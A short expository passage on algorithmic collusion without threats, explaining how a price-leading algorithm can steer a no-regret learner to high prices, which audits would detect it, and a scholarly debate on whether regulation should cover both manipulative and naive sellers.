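The leader's prices don't depend on anything the learner does, so an investigator would find no punishments. Shuffling the prices or resetting the learner would make no difference. Replacing the leader with a naive learner would reveal the effect, because Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that in this market two mean-based no-regret sellers end up at the competitive price. A regret audit would also flag the leader. If the learner charges 0.99, the leader earns only 0.37 per round, when it could earn 0.98 by undercutting the learner. The learner would pass the audit, because it is responding as well as it can.

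Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to cover such cases. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, disagrees, arguing that collusion requires both sellers to be complicit and that the learner is behaving competitively, though he accepts that the leader is not behaving competitively. He concludes that regulation has to cover both manipulative and naive sellers if prices are to be competitive, because a regulator may struggle to tell them apart. Such a rule would not require the regulator to prove intent.
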